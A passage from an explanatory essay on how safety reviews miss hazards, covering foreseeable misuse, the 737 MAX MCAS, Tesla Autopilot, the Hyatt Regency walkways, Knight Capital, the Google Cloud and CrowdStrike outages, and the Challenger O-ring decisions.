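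Their argument doesn't change the form of Dallard's formula, because the formula requires only that the average push grow with the deck's speed. It has more effect on which bridges a reviewer would worry about. Belykh and colleagues find that unsynchronised walkers can destabilise bridges over a wide range of frequencies. A reviewer who assumed that walkers must synchronise before a bridge can sway could miss this risk in a span whose natural frequency is far from one cycle a second. Part of the sway in the Millennium Bridge's central span was at about 0.5 hertz, half the usual rhythm of a walker's sideways push.

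## Use that the designers did not intend or expect

Some products fail because people use them in ways the designers did not intend, unlike the Millennium Bridge, which swayed when people walked across it as Arup had intended them to. Others fail because people react to a fault in ways the designers did not expect. Reviewers usually have a written account of how people will use the product but rarely get to watch anyone use it.

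### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and abnormal use

CEN-CENELEC (2021), the European standards bodies, describe intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. But safety standards also make designers responsible for some uses that go against the instructions. These are called *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which Electropedia (2013) defines as use the supplier did not intend "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, on machine safety, and ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, define it in nearly the same words. A draft revision of ISO 12100 covers it together with unintended behaviour by the operator. Typical examples are carelessness, taking the easiest way to do a job, and acting under pressure to keep a machine running.

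IEC 62366, a standard on the usability of medical devices, adds *abnormal use*, in which a user deliberately goes against the instructions in a way the manufacturer can't reasonably do more to prevent through the design of the controls, displays and warnings. According to the Johner Institute's *Abnormal use or foreseeable misuse?* (2025), manufacturers' obligations depend on the type of use.

In the tank example, a worker who follows the instructions but presses the wrong button makes an error in normal use. One who switches the controller to manual to save time, then walks off while the tank fills, misuses it in a foreseeable way. A worker who floods the room on purpose uses the system abnormally. Taping the float switch down because it keeps interrupting the work is harder to classify. It's deliberate, but people disable inconvenient safety devices so often that a designer should probably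 expect it.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act has a similar definition of foreseeable misuse, which also covers interaction with other systems. Its definition of "intended purpose" includes uses the provider describes in sales material as well as in the instructions, so a company can't advertise a use and then call it misuse in the manual. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to take account of data collected after release. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that the EU has postponed the duties for the large group of high-risk systems in Annex III to December 2027, so there is little experience yet of how authorities will apply the rule.

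Manufacturers are the first to decide which misuse is foreseeable, in their own risk analysis. They have a reason to keep the list short, because each entry may require a design change. Committees that write standards can add to it, and *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, urges them to. Regulators and courts usually decide only after an accident, when hindsight can make almost any use look foreseeable. NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, took the position in its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* (2022) that a vehicle can have a defect even when its driver misuses it, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

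### Hazards without a fault

Cars that steer and brake for the driver can be dangerous even when every component works as specified. For example, a camera may not recognise a lorry lying on its side, or a driver may stop watching the road. ISO 21448 defines *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from such causes (ISO, 2022). The standard covers both specifications that omit something the car needs to handle and systems that don't perform well enough in some conditions. The software company itemis points out that adding a second camera of the same type doesn't help with a performance limit, because both cameras have the same weakness.

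ISO also requires engineers to analyse direct and indirect misuse. Switching on a motorway feature in a city is direct misuse, because it puts the system in conditions it cannot handle. Looking at a phone while the system drives is indirect misuse, because it leaves nobody ready to correct the system's mistakes.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can discover unknown scenarios by analysing the design, driving test cars or reading crash reports. They can then make the unsafe ones safe by changing the system or preventing its use in those conditions. Scenarios can also become unsafe again. Software that handled the old road layout may mishandle a new one, and drivers who were careful in their first week may become less careful after months without trouble.

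Nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios, since anything on the list would be known. The aim is therefore statistical. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers need to show that a car is sufficiently unlikely to meet further scenarios of this kind. One way to estimate how much is still missing is a formula developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If engineers record $n$ difficult situations, and $f_1$ types of situation appear only once, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is about

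$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

With 10,000 recorded situations and 50 types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next situation is of a new type is 0.5%. A car that meets ten difficult situations a day would then meet a new type about every 20 days. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new types are, and it depends on future driving resembling the sample. If the company recorded only professional test drivers, it may have learned little about what ordinary owners do.

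### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines added lift and made the controls feel lighter than regulations allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing expected MCAS to activate only in unusual manoeuvres.

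The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading soon after take-off. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An FMEA is good at listing failures such as a faulty sensor, but Boeing misjudged what would follow from one. It assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, stop it with the trim switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. Official guidance allowed Boeing to assume they would react within about four seconds.

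Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly also affected the hardware. Regulators do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but this assumption led Boeing to class an unwanted MCAS activation as less serious than catastrophic, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about this result.

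The pilot's reaction time became more important when Boeing changed the design. In the early safety assessment, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the movement after $t$ seconds was

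$$\min(0.27t,\ L),$$

where $L$ is the limit.

| Time before the pilot responds | Movement with a limit of 0.6° | Movement with a limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, MCAS moved the stabilizer no further in ten seconds than in four, but under the new limit it moved it more than twice as far in ten seconds as in four. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so a larger angle is not necessarily more dangerous, and Boeing judged the new version no more hazardous than the old. But the limit applied to each activation separately. If a pilot used the trim switches and then released them while the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

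Many of the FAA staff who should have questioned this did not know enough about the system. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the higher limit, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

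### What the pilots faced

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots, but under unrealistically easy conditions. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but did not get the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading produces.

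In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes the alarms as a "cacophony". The Lion Air pilots had no reason to suspect MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the FAA's approval. The Ethiopian crew knew about it from warnings issued after the first crash, and they cut power to the stabilizer's motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

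A design for thousands of aircraft has to allow for some crews responding badly. Even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, the FAA estimated after the first crash that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The House committee criticised the agency for letting the aircraft keep flying. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely after a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, helped them diagnose it. Boeing's defenders could therefore argue that a well-trained crew would have survived. The NTSB did not analyse the crews' actions in its report, so it neither blamed nor cleared them.

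The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included considering how all the alerts from a failure affect pilots and developing better ways to validate assumptions about pilots' responses. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) notes that the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. Boeing could therefore follow the guidance without testing how pilots would respond to multiple alerts.

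### Tesla's Autopilot and the attention of drivers

The 737 pilots were trying to control the aircraft, whereas some drivers using Tesla's Autopilot stopped paying attention. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) gives the results of a long investigation. Investigators examined 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were too poor. They divided the other 467 into three groups:

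- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet, although Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

Drivers' foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

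Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 156 metres in five seconds, and an alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in roughly 120 metres. In 82% of the crashes where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

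These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. The system relied mainly on detecting force on the steering wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The check could therefore meet its specification without ensuring that drivers paid attention, which Tesla needed them to do.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other companies and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", because other companies generally used words such as "assist".

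Engineers had known about one of these scenarios for years. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing its path, and the driver died. Tesla began disabling Autopilot for the rest of a drive when people ignored its warnings, and NHTSA later closed its first investigation without identifying a defect trend. In July 2023, in another fatal crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across a highway in Virginia. Under ISO 21448, the scenario was by then known but still unsafe.

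The investigation doesn't establish how often Autopilot crashes per mile, or whether drivers would have crashed less without it. Most of the crashes Tesla learns of automatically are severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The regulator therefore relied on the details of individual crashes, which are good evidence that many of them were avoidable.

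Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings, although Electrek (2024) reported that the company did not agree with the findings behind the recall. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. The agency had 20 reports of crashes in updated cars, and part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The Associated Press (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the update.

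According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated almost 99% of the recalled cars by January 2026. That figure doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention, and the regulator does not appear to have published a conclusion on that question. A separate investigation covers Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the regulator moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *EA26002 Open Resume* (2026) says investigators will examine how well the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver.

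### How much misuse a designer can be expected to handle

Manufacturers can fairly object that they cannot answer for everything people do. Tesla told drivers to supervise Autopilot, and a driver who looks at a phone instead has made a choice. Designers could hardly sell a kitchen knife if they had to prevent every conceivable misuse. Preventing misuse also has drawbacks. A system that switches itself off too readily may annoy careful drivers, and extra warnings can make things worse, as they did for the pilots of the 737 MAX.

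The law requires designers to address only misuse that is *reasonably* foreseeable. Other carmakers sold cars to drivers similar to Tesla's but chose designs that did more to keep the driver involved, so Tesla could have done more about inattention without having to predict each crash.

Misuse that nobody in the review has thought of is harder to deal with. Watching real users helps, because the observer does not have to imagine the behaviour first. If one user in ten does something dangerous, watching 20 people gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If one in 10,000 does it, a company would need to watch nearly 7,000 people for an even chance of seeing it. A small trial can reveal common habits that reviewers have missed, but it is likely to miss rare ones. It will also miss habits that take months to develop, unless the company keeps watching after release. Crash reports cover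 rare behaviour and long use, but only after people have been hurt.

Observation also helps little if the test leaves out what makes the task difficult, or if the company ignores the result. Boeing made both mistakes. Its simulator tests lacked the competing alarms, and it did not change the design after a test pilot responded slowly.

Designers can also make a product less dependent on how people behave. On the redesigned 737 MAX, MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree significantly (FAA, 2021). It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes give a crew that takes ten seconds to understand the problem a much better chance of surviving it.

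## Changes made after approval and faults that appear at deployment

Boeing made MCAS stronger after its early safety assessment, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Almost any design can change after review. The system that is finally built or run combines the approved version with later changes, old parts that nobody has removed, and its *configuration*, the settings and data that a program reads while it runs.

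In a *configuration mismatch*, two of these pieces do not fit each other, often because someone has updated only one of them. Each may have passed its own review. The failure appears only when people install the change or first use it, which may be years after anyone last looked at the older piece.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The plans that Kansas City's building officials approved for the Hyatt Regency hotel showed three walkways hanging from the roof of the lobby. The second-floor and fourth-floor walkways hung one above the other on the same steel rods. Each rod ran from the roof through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway and then through one under the second-floor walkway, with a nut and washer beneath each beam to hold it up.

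During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ended at the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod hung from that beam, four inches away. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, both walkways fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people.

The change doubles the load on the nut beneath the fourth-floor beam, though it looks harmless because the same walkways still hang from the same roof. Suppose each walkway puts a load of $W$ on each rod. With one long rod, that nut carries only $W$, from the fourth-floor walkway, because the second-floor walkway rests on its own nut further down. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut beneath that beam carries $2W$. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's legs, the rope carries no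 more than before, but the upper one's hands have to support two people.

| Part | Load with one long rod | Load with two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod above the fourth floor | $2W$ | $2W$ |
| Rod between the two floors | $W$ | $W$ |
| Connection at the second floor | $W$ | $W$ |
| Connection at the fourth floor | $W$ | $2W$ |

Only the last load changed, so a reviewer who checked just the rods would have found no difference.

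In *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) measured the strength of the walkway connections for the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST. They loaded copies of the connections until they failed and compared the results with the city's building code, which implied a strength of at least 1.67 times the design load.

| Fourth-floor connection (pounds) | One long rod | Two rods |
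|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 | 40,700 |
| Strength required | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20,500 | 18,600 |
| Actual as a share of required | 60% | 27% |

The original design was therefore inadequate too. Walkways built to it would still have survived that evening, because no connection would have carried more than about 11,500 pounds. As built, the walkways' own weight used up nearly all the strength of the fourth-floor connections. Marshall and colleagues estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways, and that their weight raised the load on the most heavily loaded connection to about 21,400 pounds. Once one connection failed, the others could not carry its load. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately, stayed up, although its connections had only about 53% of the required strength.

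The change would have been unacceptable even if the original weakness had been corrected. A connection that just met the code with one rod could hold 33,900 pounds. That was enough for that evening's crowd, but with two rods the connection had to be designed for 40,700 pounds.

The engineers missed several chances to notice the doubling, which Bernhardt (2016) describes in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, drawing on a chronology by Gregory Luth. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's proposal conditionally and asked for a formal change request, which the fabricator never submitted. The engineer and the designer who knew the background had already left the firm. The fabricator passed its unfinished shop drawings to an outside company, whose detailer assumed that somebody had designed the connection. A technician reviewing the drawings asked about the strength of the steel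 in the rods, but the project manager answered from memory.

Nobody had designed the connection. The project engineer, Daniel Duncan, testified that he had intended the fabricator to do so. A state commission found that his drawings indicated the opposite, and that he had assured the architects the two-rod connection was safe when he had not done the calculations. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the loss of his licence in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988).

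The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the shop drawings. But according to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, neither Duncan nor his superior, Jack Gillum, had reviewed the drawings that showed the change. A technician had checked sizes and materials, although the firm's policy required a more thorough check for a connection whose failure could bring down the whole structure.

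Bernhardt warns engineers not to rely on shop drawing review to find design errors, because its purpose is to confirm that the fabricator has understood the design. That is reasonable if the design has not changed. But the two rods, like Citicorp's bolts, were changes a fabricator made to a finished design. The review meant to catch design errors was already over, and the people doing the next review were not looking for them.

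### Knight Capital's eighth server

It is even easier to lose track of versions in software, because one program may run on many machines that look exactly alike. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the history of a fault that took years to appear:

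1. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and the program stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Without it, Power Peg had no way to stop, but nobody retested a function that nobody used.
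3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did.
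5. On 1 August, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
6. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

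In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million completed trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

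Knight had released the new code gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution. The stages could not expose this fault, because it required both the old code and the flag:

| Code on the server | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New (seven servers) | Normal trading | Retail Liquidity Program |
| Old (eighth server) | Normal trading | Power Peg, with no working counter |

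The exchange's programme had not begun, so presumably no live order carried the flag before 1 August. Until then, the eighth server behaved like the others, and extending the staged rollout by another week would have revealed nothing. Staff also tend to watch the machines that have received the new version, but the problem here was on the one server that still lacked it.

A mixture of old and new servers is not unusual in itself. Any rollout that updates a few servers at a time passes through such mixtures, and this one was harmless as long as nobody used the flag. The mistake was to start accepting flagged orders before anyone had confirmed that all eight servers were ready. Knight could have tried the flag on a few tiny orders first. If the orders had reached the servers evenly, ten of them would have had a

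$$1-\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{10}\approx 74\%$$

chance of hitting the old code at least once. Choosing a new flag would have been simpler still, since the old code would presumably have ignored it.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad release, but here the previous version was safe only if orders didn't carry the flag. Flagged orders were still arriving, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too.

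### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google also rolled out a change in stages without running the part that would fail. On 29 May 2025, it added new checks to Service Control, a system that compares customers' requests with their permissions and usage limits, and installed them region by region. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the failing code "was never exercised during this rollout" because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change.

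That change came on 12 June, in a policy with unintended blank fields. Google had released the code in stages, but its systems copied the policy that triggered it to every region within seconds, because Google manages usage limits globally. In each region, the new code tried to use a missing value and crashed repeatedly. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025* (2025) describes how Google could then no longer authorise requests properly, which disrupted many services that relied on its cloud.

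Google's engineers had provided a "red button" for switching off the new checks. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, the incident began at 10:49 a.m. and engineers used the switch at 11:30, although they had narrowed down the cause within ten minutes of starting work. Most regions stabilised within two hours. The button limited the damage, but a switch that people have to operate takes time, and Knight lost its $460 million in a similar period of about 40 minutes.

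In a longer extract posted by Ventrata, Google blames the lack of error handling (code that deals with a missing value without crashing) and the lack of a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn the checks on gradually. Error handling would have prevented the crash whenever the bad policy arrived, but the feature flag might not have. If engineers had turned the checks on everywhere while every policy was complete, the first policy with blank fields would still have crashed every region at once.

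### Twenty-one fields at CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike had a similar problem in July 2024, when a faulty update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a cycle of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Its Falcon sensor program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Between sensor releases, the company sends out files of patterns for recognising new kinds of attack. It treats these files as configuration data, not code.

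CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in the number of input fields. A new type of pattern, added in a February 2024 release, was defined with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. If a pattern required the sensor to examine the twenty-first, the sensor would read past the end of its list and crash the computer.

This did no harm for five months because the 12 automated test cases and the first updates all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not have to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which had a specific condition in that field instead of a wildcard.

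CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed the file because it matched the written definition, which called for 21 inputs. The sensor, the program that had to read the file, supplied only 20, but the validator did not check the file against the sensor.

Outside certification gave little protection either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor to Microsoft's testing programme, which tests it with the pattern files current at the time. The approval therefore applies to a combination of sensor and files that customers stop using as soon as the next file arrives.

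In this case a staged rollout would probably have exposed the fault. The file crashed a computer the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, so a short trial on a few ordinary machines should have been enough. CrowdStrike had not released these files in stages, but afterwards it introduced a trial group followed by progressively larger ones, and let customers choose when to receive the files. Because the files are meant to keep up with new attacks, delay leaves customers without the latest protection. That may justify short stages, but hardly justifies sending a file to every customer before running it on a few machines.

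### What could have stopped each failure

Some precautions would have helped in one case and done nothing in another:

| Precaution | Hyatt Regency | Knight | Google | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second check of what people installed or built | Yes, with a new load calculation | Yes | No, every region had the intended code | Only by comparing the fields with the sensor's inputs |
| Limit on output | Not applicable | Yes | No | No |
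| Automatic stop | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, if it stopped the policy from spreading | Yes, if it stopped the rollout |
| Removal of dead code | Not applicable | Yes | No, the code was new | No, the code was new |

The second check takes the least work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses. A program can do this as well as a technician, by checking the version on every server and refusing flagged orders until all the versions match. At the Hyatt, anyone who compared the shop drawings with the approved plans would have seen two rods in place of one, but would still have had to work out the new load. CrowdStrike wrote a check for the number of inputs on the day of the outage and was using it eight days later, so it was easy to create once somebody knew it was necessary.

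A limit on output can stop a fault that nobody knew about, as the Therac-20's fuses stopped a dangerous beam whatever its cause. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The 212 parent orders led to nearly 19,000 executions each, so a rule that halted the router whenever it traded more shares than a customer had ordered would have acted almost immediately. An ordinary busy day would not have triggered the rule, because it depends on the ratio of shares traded to shares ordered.

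Knight did have other limits, but they could not stop the router. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that amount in the first second, since

$$\frac{\$6.65\text{ billion}}{45\times60\text{ seconds}}\approx\$2.5\text{ million per second}.$$

But Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool relied on people to watch the screen, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from. A separate control on prices did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

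Automatic stops can also do harm. Cutting off Knight's router by mistake would have interrupted trading for many customers, so somebody has to choose the threshold carefully and decide in advance who may restart the system. And a limit on excessive output doesn't help when the program produces nothing, as happened at Google. It would have been better there to automatically reject the incomplete policy and keep using the last one that worked.

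Knight could have eliminated its hazard at any time after 2003 by removing the dead code. But a deletion has to be installed on every server, and the eighth server was dangerous because Knight's attempt to delete Power Peg had failed there. It would have been safer to delete the old function and confirm that it was gone before reusing the flag. Google and CrowdStrike wanted to keep their faulty code, which was new, so testers would have had to run the unused part deliberately, for example with a blank policy. CrowdStrike now tests every field of every pattern type with something other than a wildcard.

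Knight's own reviews had not led to these precautions. In 2011, its compliance department checked whether the firm's risk controls satisfied a new SEC rule. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

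## How repeated reviews come to accept anomalies

People can gradually come to accept anomalies they once treated as warnings, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*. When an organisation decides that a warning sign is harmless, that decision can lead it to judge the next one more leniently. Vaughan developed the idea from the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

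In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies again.

If the shuttle returns safely, reviewers use the flight as evidence in the next review. They then compare new damage with the damage they have already accepted and stop discussing the original requirement. If they always accept damage up to 25% worse than the worst so far, then after ten such increases they will accept damage $1.25^{10}\approx9.3$ times as bad as the first, although nobody approved a large increase.

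### The O-rings, flight by flight

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. At each *field joint*, where crews at the launch site connected two steel segments, a pair of rubber O-rings about a quarter inch thick kept the burning gas inside. Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch these rings.

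A pressure test in 1977 showed that the field joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The second ring might therefore lose contact with the metal and be useless as a backup. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In 1980 NASA still rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. Marshall removed the R in December 1982. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, and the shuttle flew a week later.

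Before every launch, information passed from the contractor up to NASA headquarters through a series of Flight Readiness Reviews. The Rogers Commission traced what these reviews recorded about the O-rings. The table lists every flight with measured erosion of a primary O-ring and gives the depth in thousandths of an inch.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Field joint | Nozzle joint | What a later top-level review recorded |
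|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, Nov 1981 | 70°F | 53 | – | Nothing |
| 41-B, Feb 1984 | 57°F | 40 | 39 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C, Apr 1984 | 63°F | – | 34 | Nothing |
| 41-D, Aug 1984 | 70°F | 28 | 46 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, Jan 1985 | 53°F | 38 | – | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, Apr 1985 | 67°F | – | 68 | Nothing |
| 51-B, Apr 1985 | 75°F | – | 171 | "Closed" |
| 51-G, Jun 1985 | 70°F | – | 23 | Nothing |
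| 51-I, Aug 1985 | 76°F | – | 64 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, Oct 1985 | 75°F | – | 75 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, Nov 1985 | 76°F | – | 39 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, Jan 1986 | 58°F | 4 | 11 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The deepest erosion in a field joint came on the second flight. Erosion then disappeared for several flights before returning, so an engineer could easily believe the problem was under control.

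The reviewers had a technical argument for accepting the erosion. In March 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 95 thousandths missing would still seal. That left a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing a newer test, in which a ring sealed with 125 thousandths missing, with the worst field-joint damage so far, 53 thousandths. His figure depended on the damage on the next flight being no worse than on previous ones.

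On flight 51-B, gas removed 171 thousandths of an inch from the first ring in the nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and then began to erode the second. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He justified this by arguing that the first ring had never sealed, and that the leak check had missed this because its pressure was too low and putty in the joint hid the gap. Marshall therefore doubled the pressure of the nozzle check.

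This explanation was plausible, but the stronger check also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% after NASA first raised the pressure, and to 88% after the second increase. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission they had known about this side effect.

Meanwhile, senior officials were hearing less about the O-rings. After flight 51-C, Thiokol's engineers wrote that cold had made gas more likely to blow past the first ring. At the top-level review, their 18-page analysis became a single chart that omitted temperature. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."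 Nobody raised the O-rings at Challenger's top-level readiness review in January.

### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart, as pressure does in the joint. At 100°F the rubber kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the first ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

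According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol recommended by telephone on the evening before the Challenger launch that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The engineers based this limit on experience. The coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight was 53°F, and that flight had the worst leakage past a first ring. NASA's Mulloy objected that the agency had no launch rule for joint temperature and that under this one it might be unable to launch until April. Someone else pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F.

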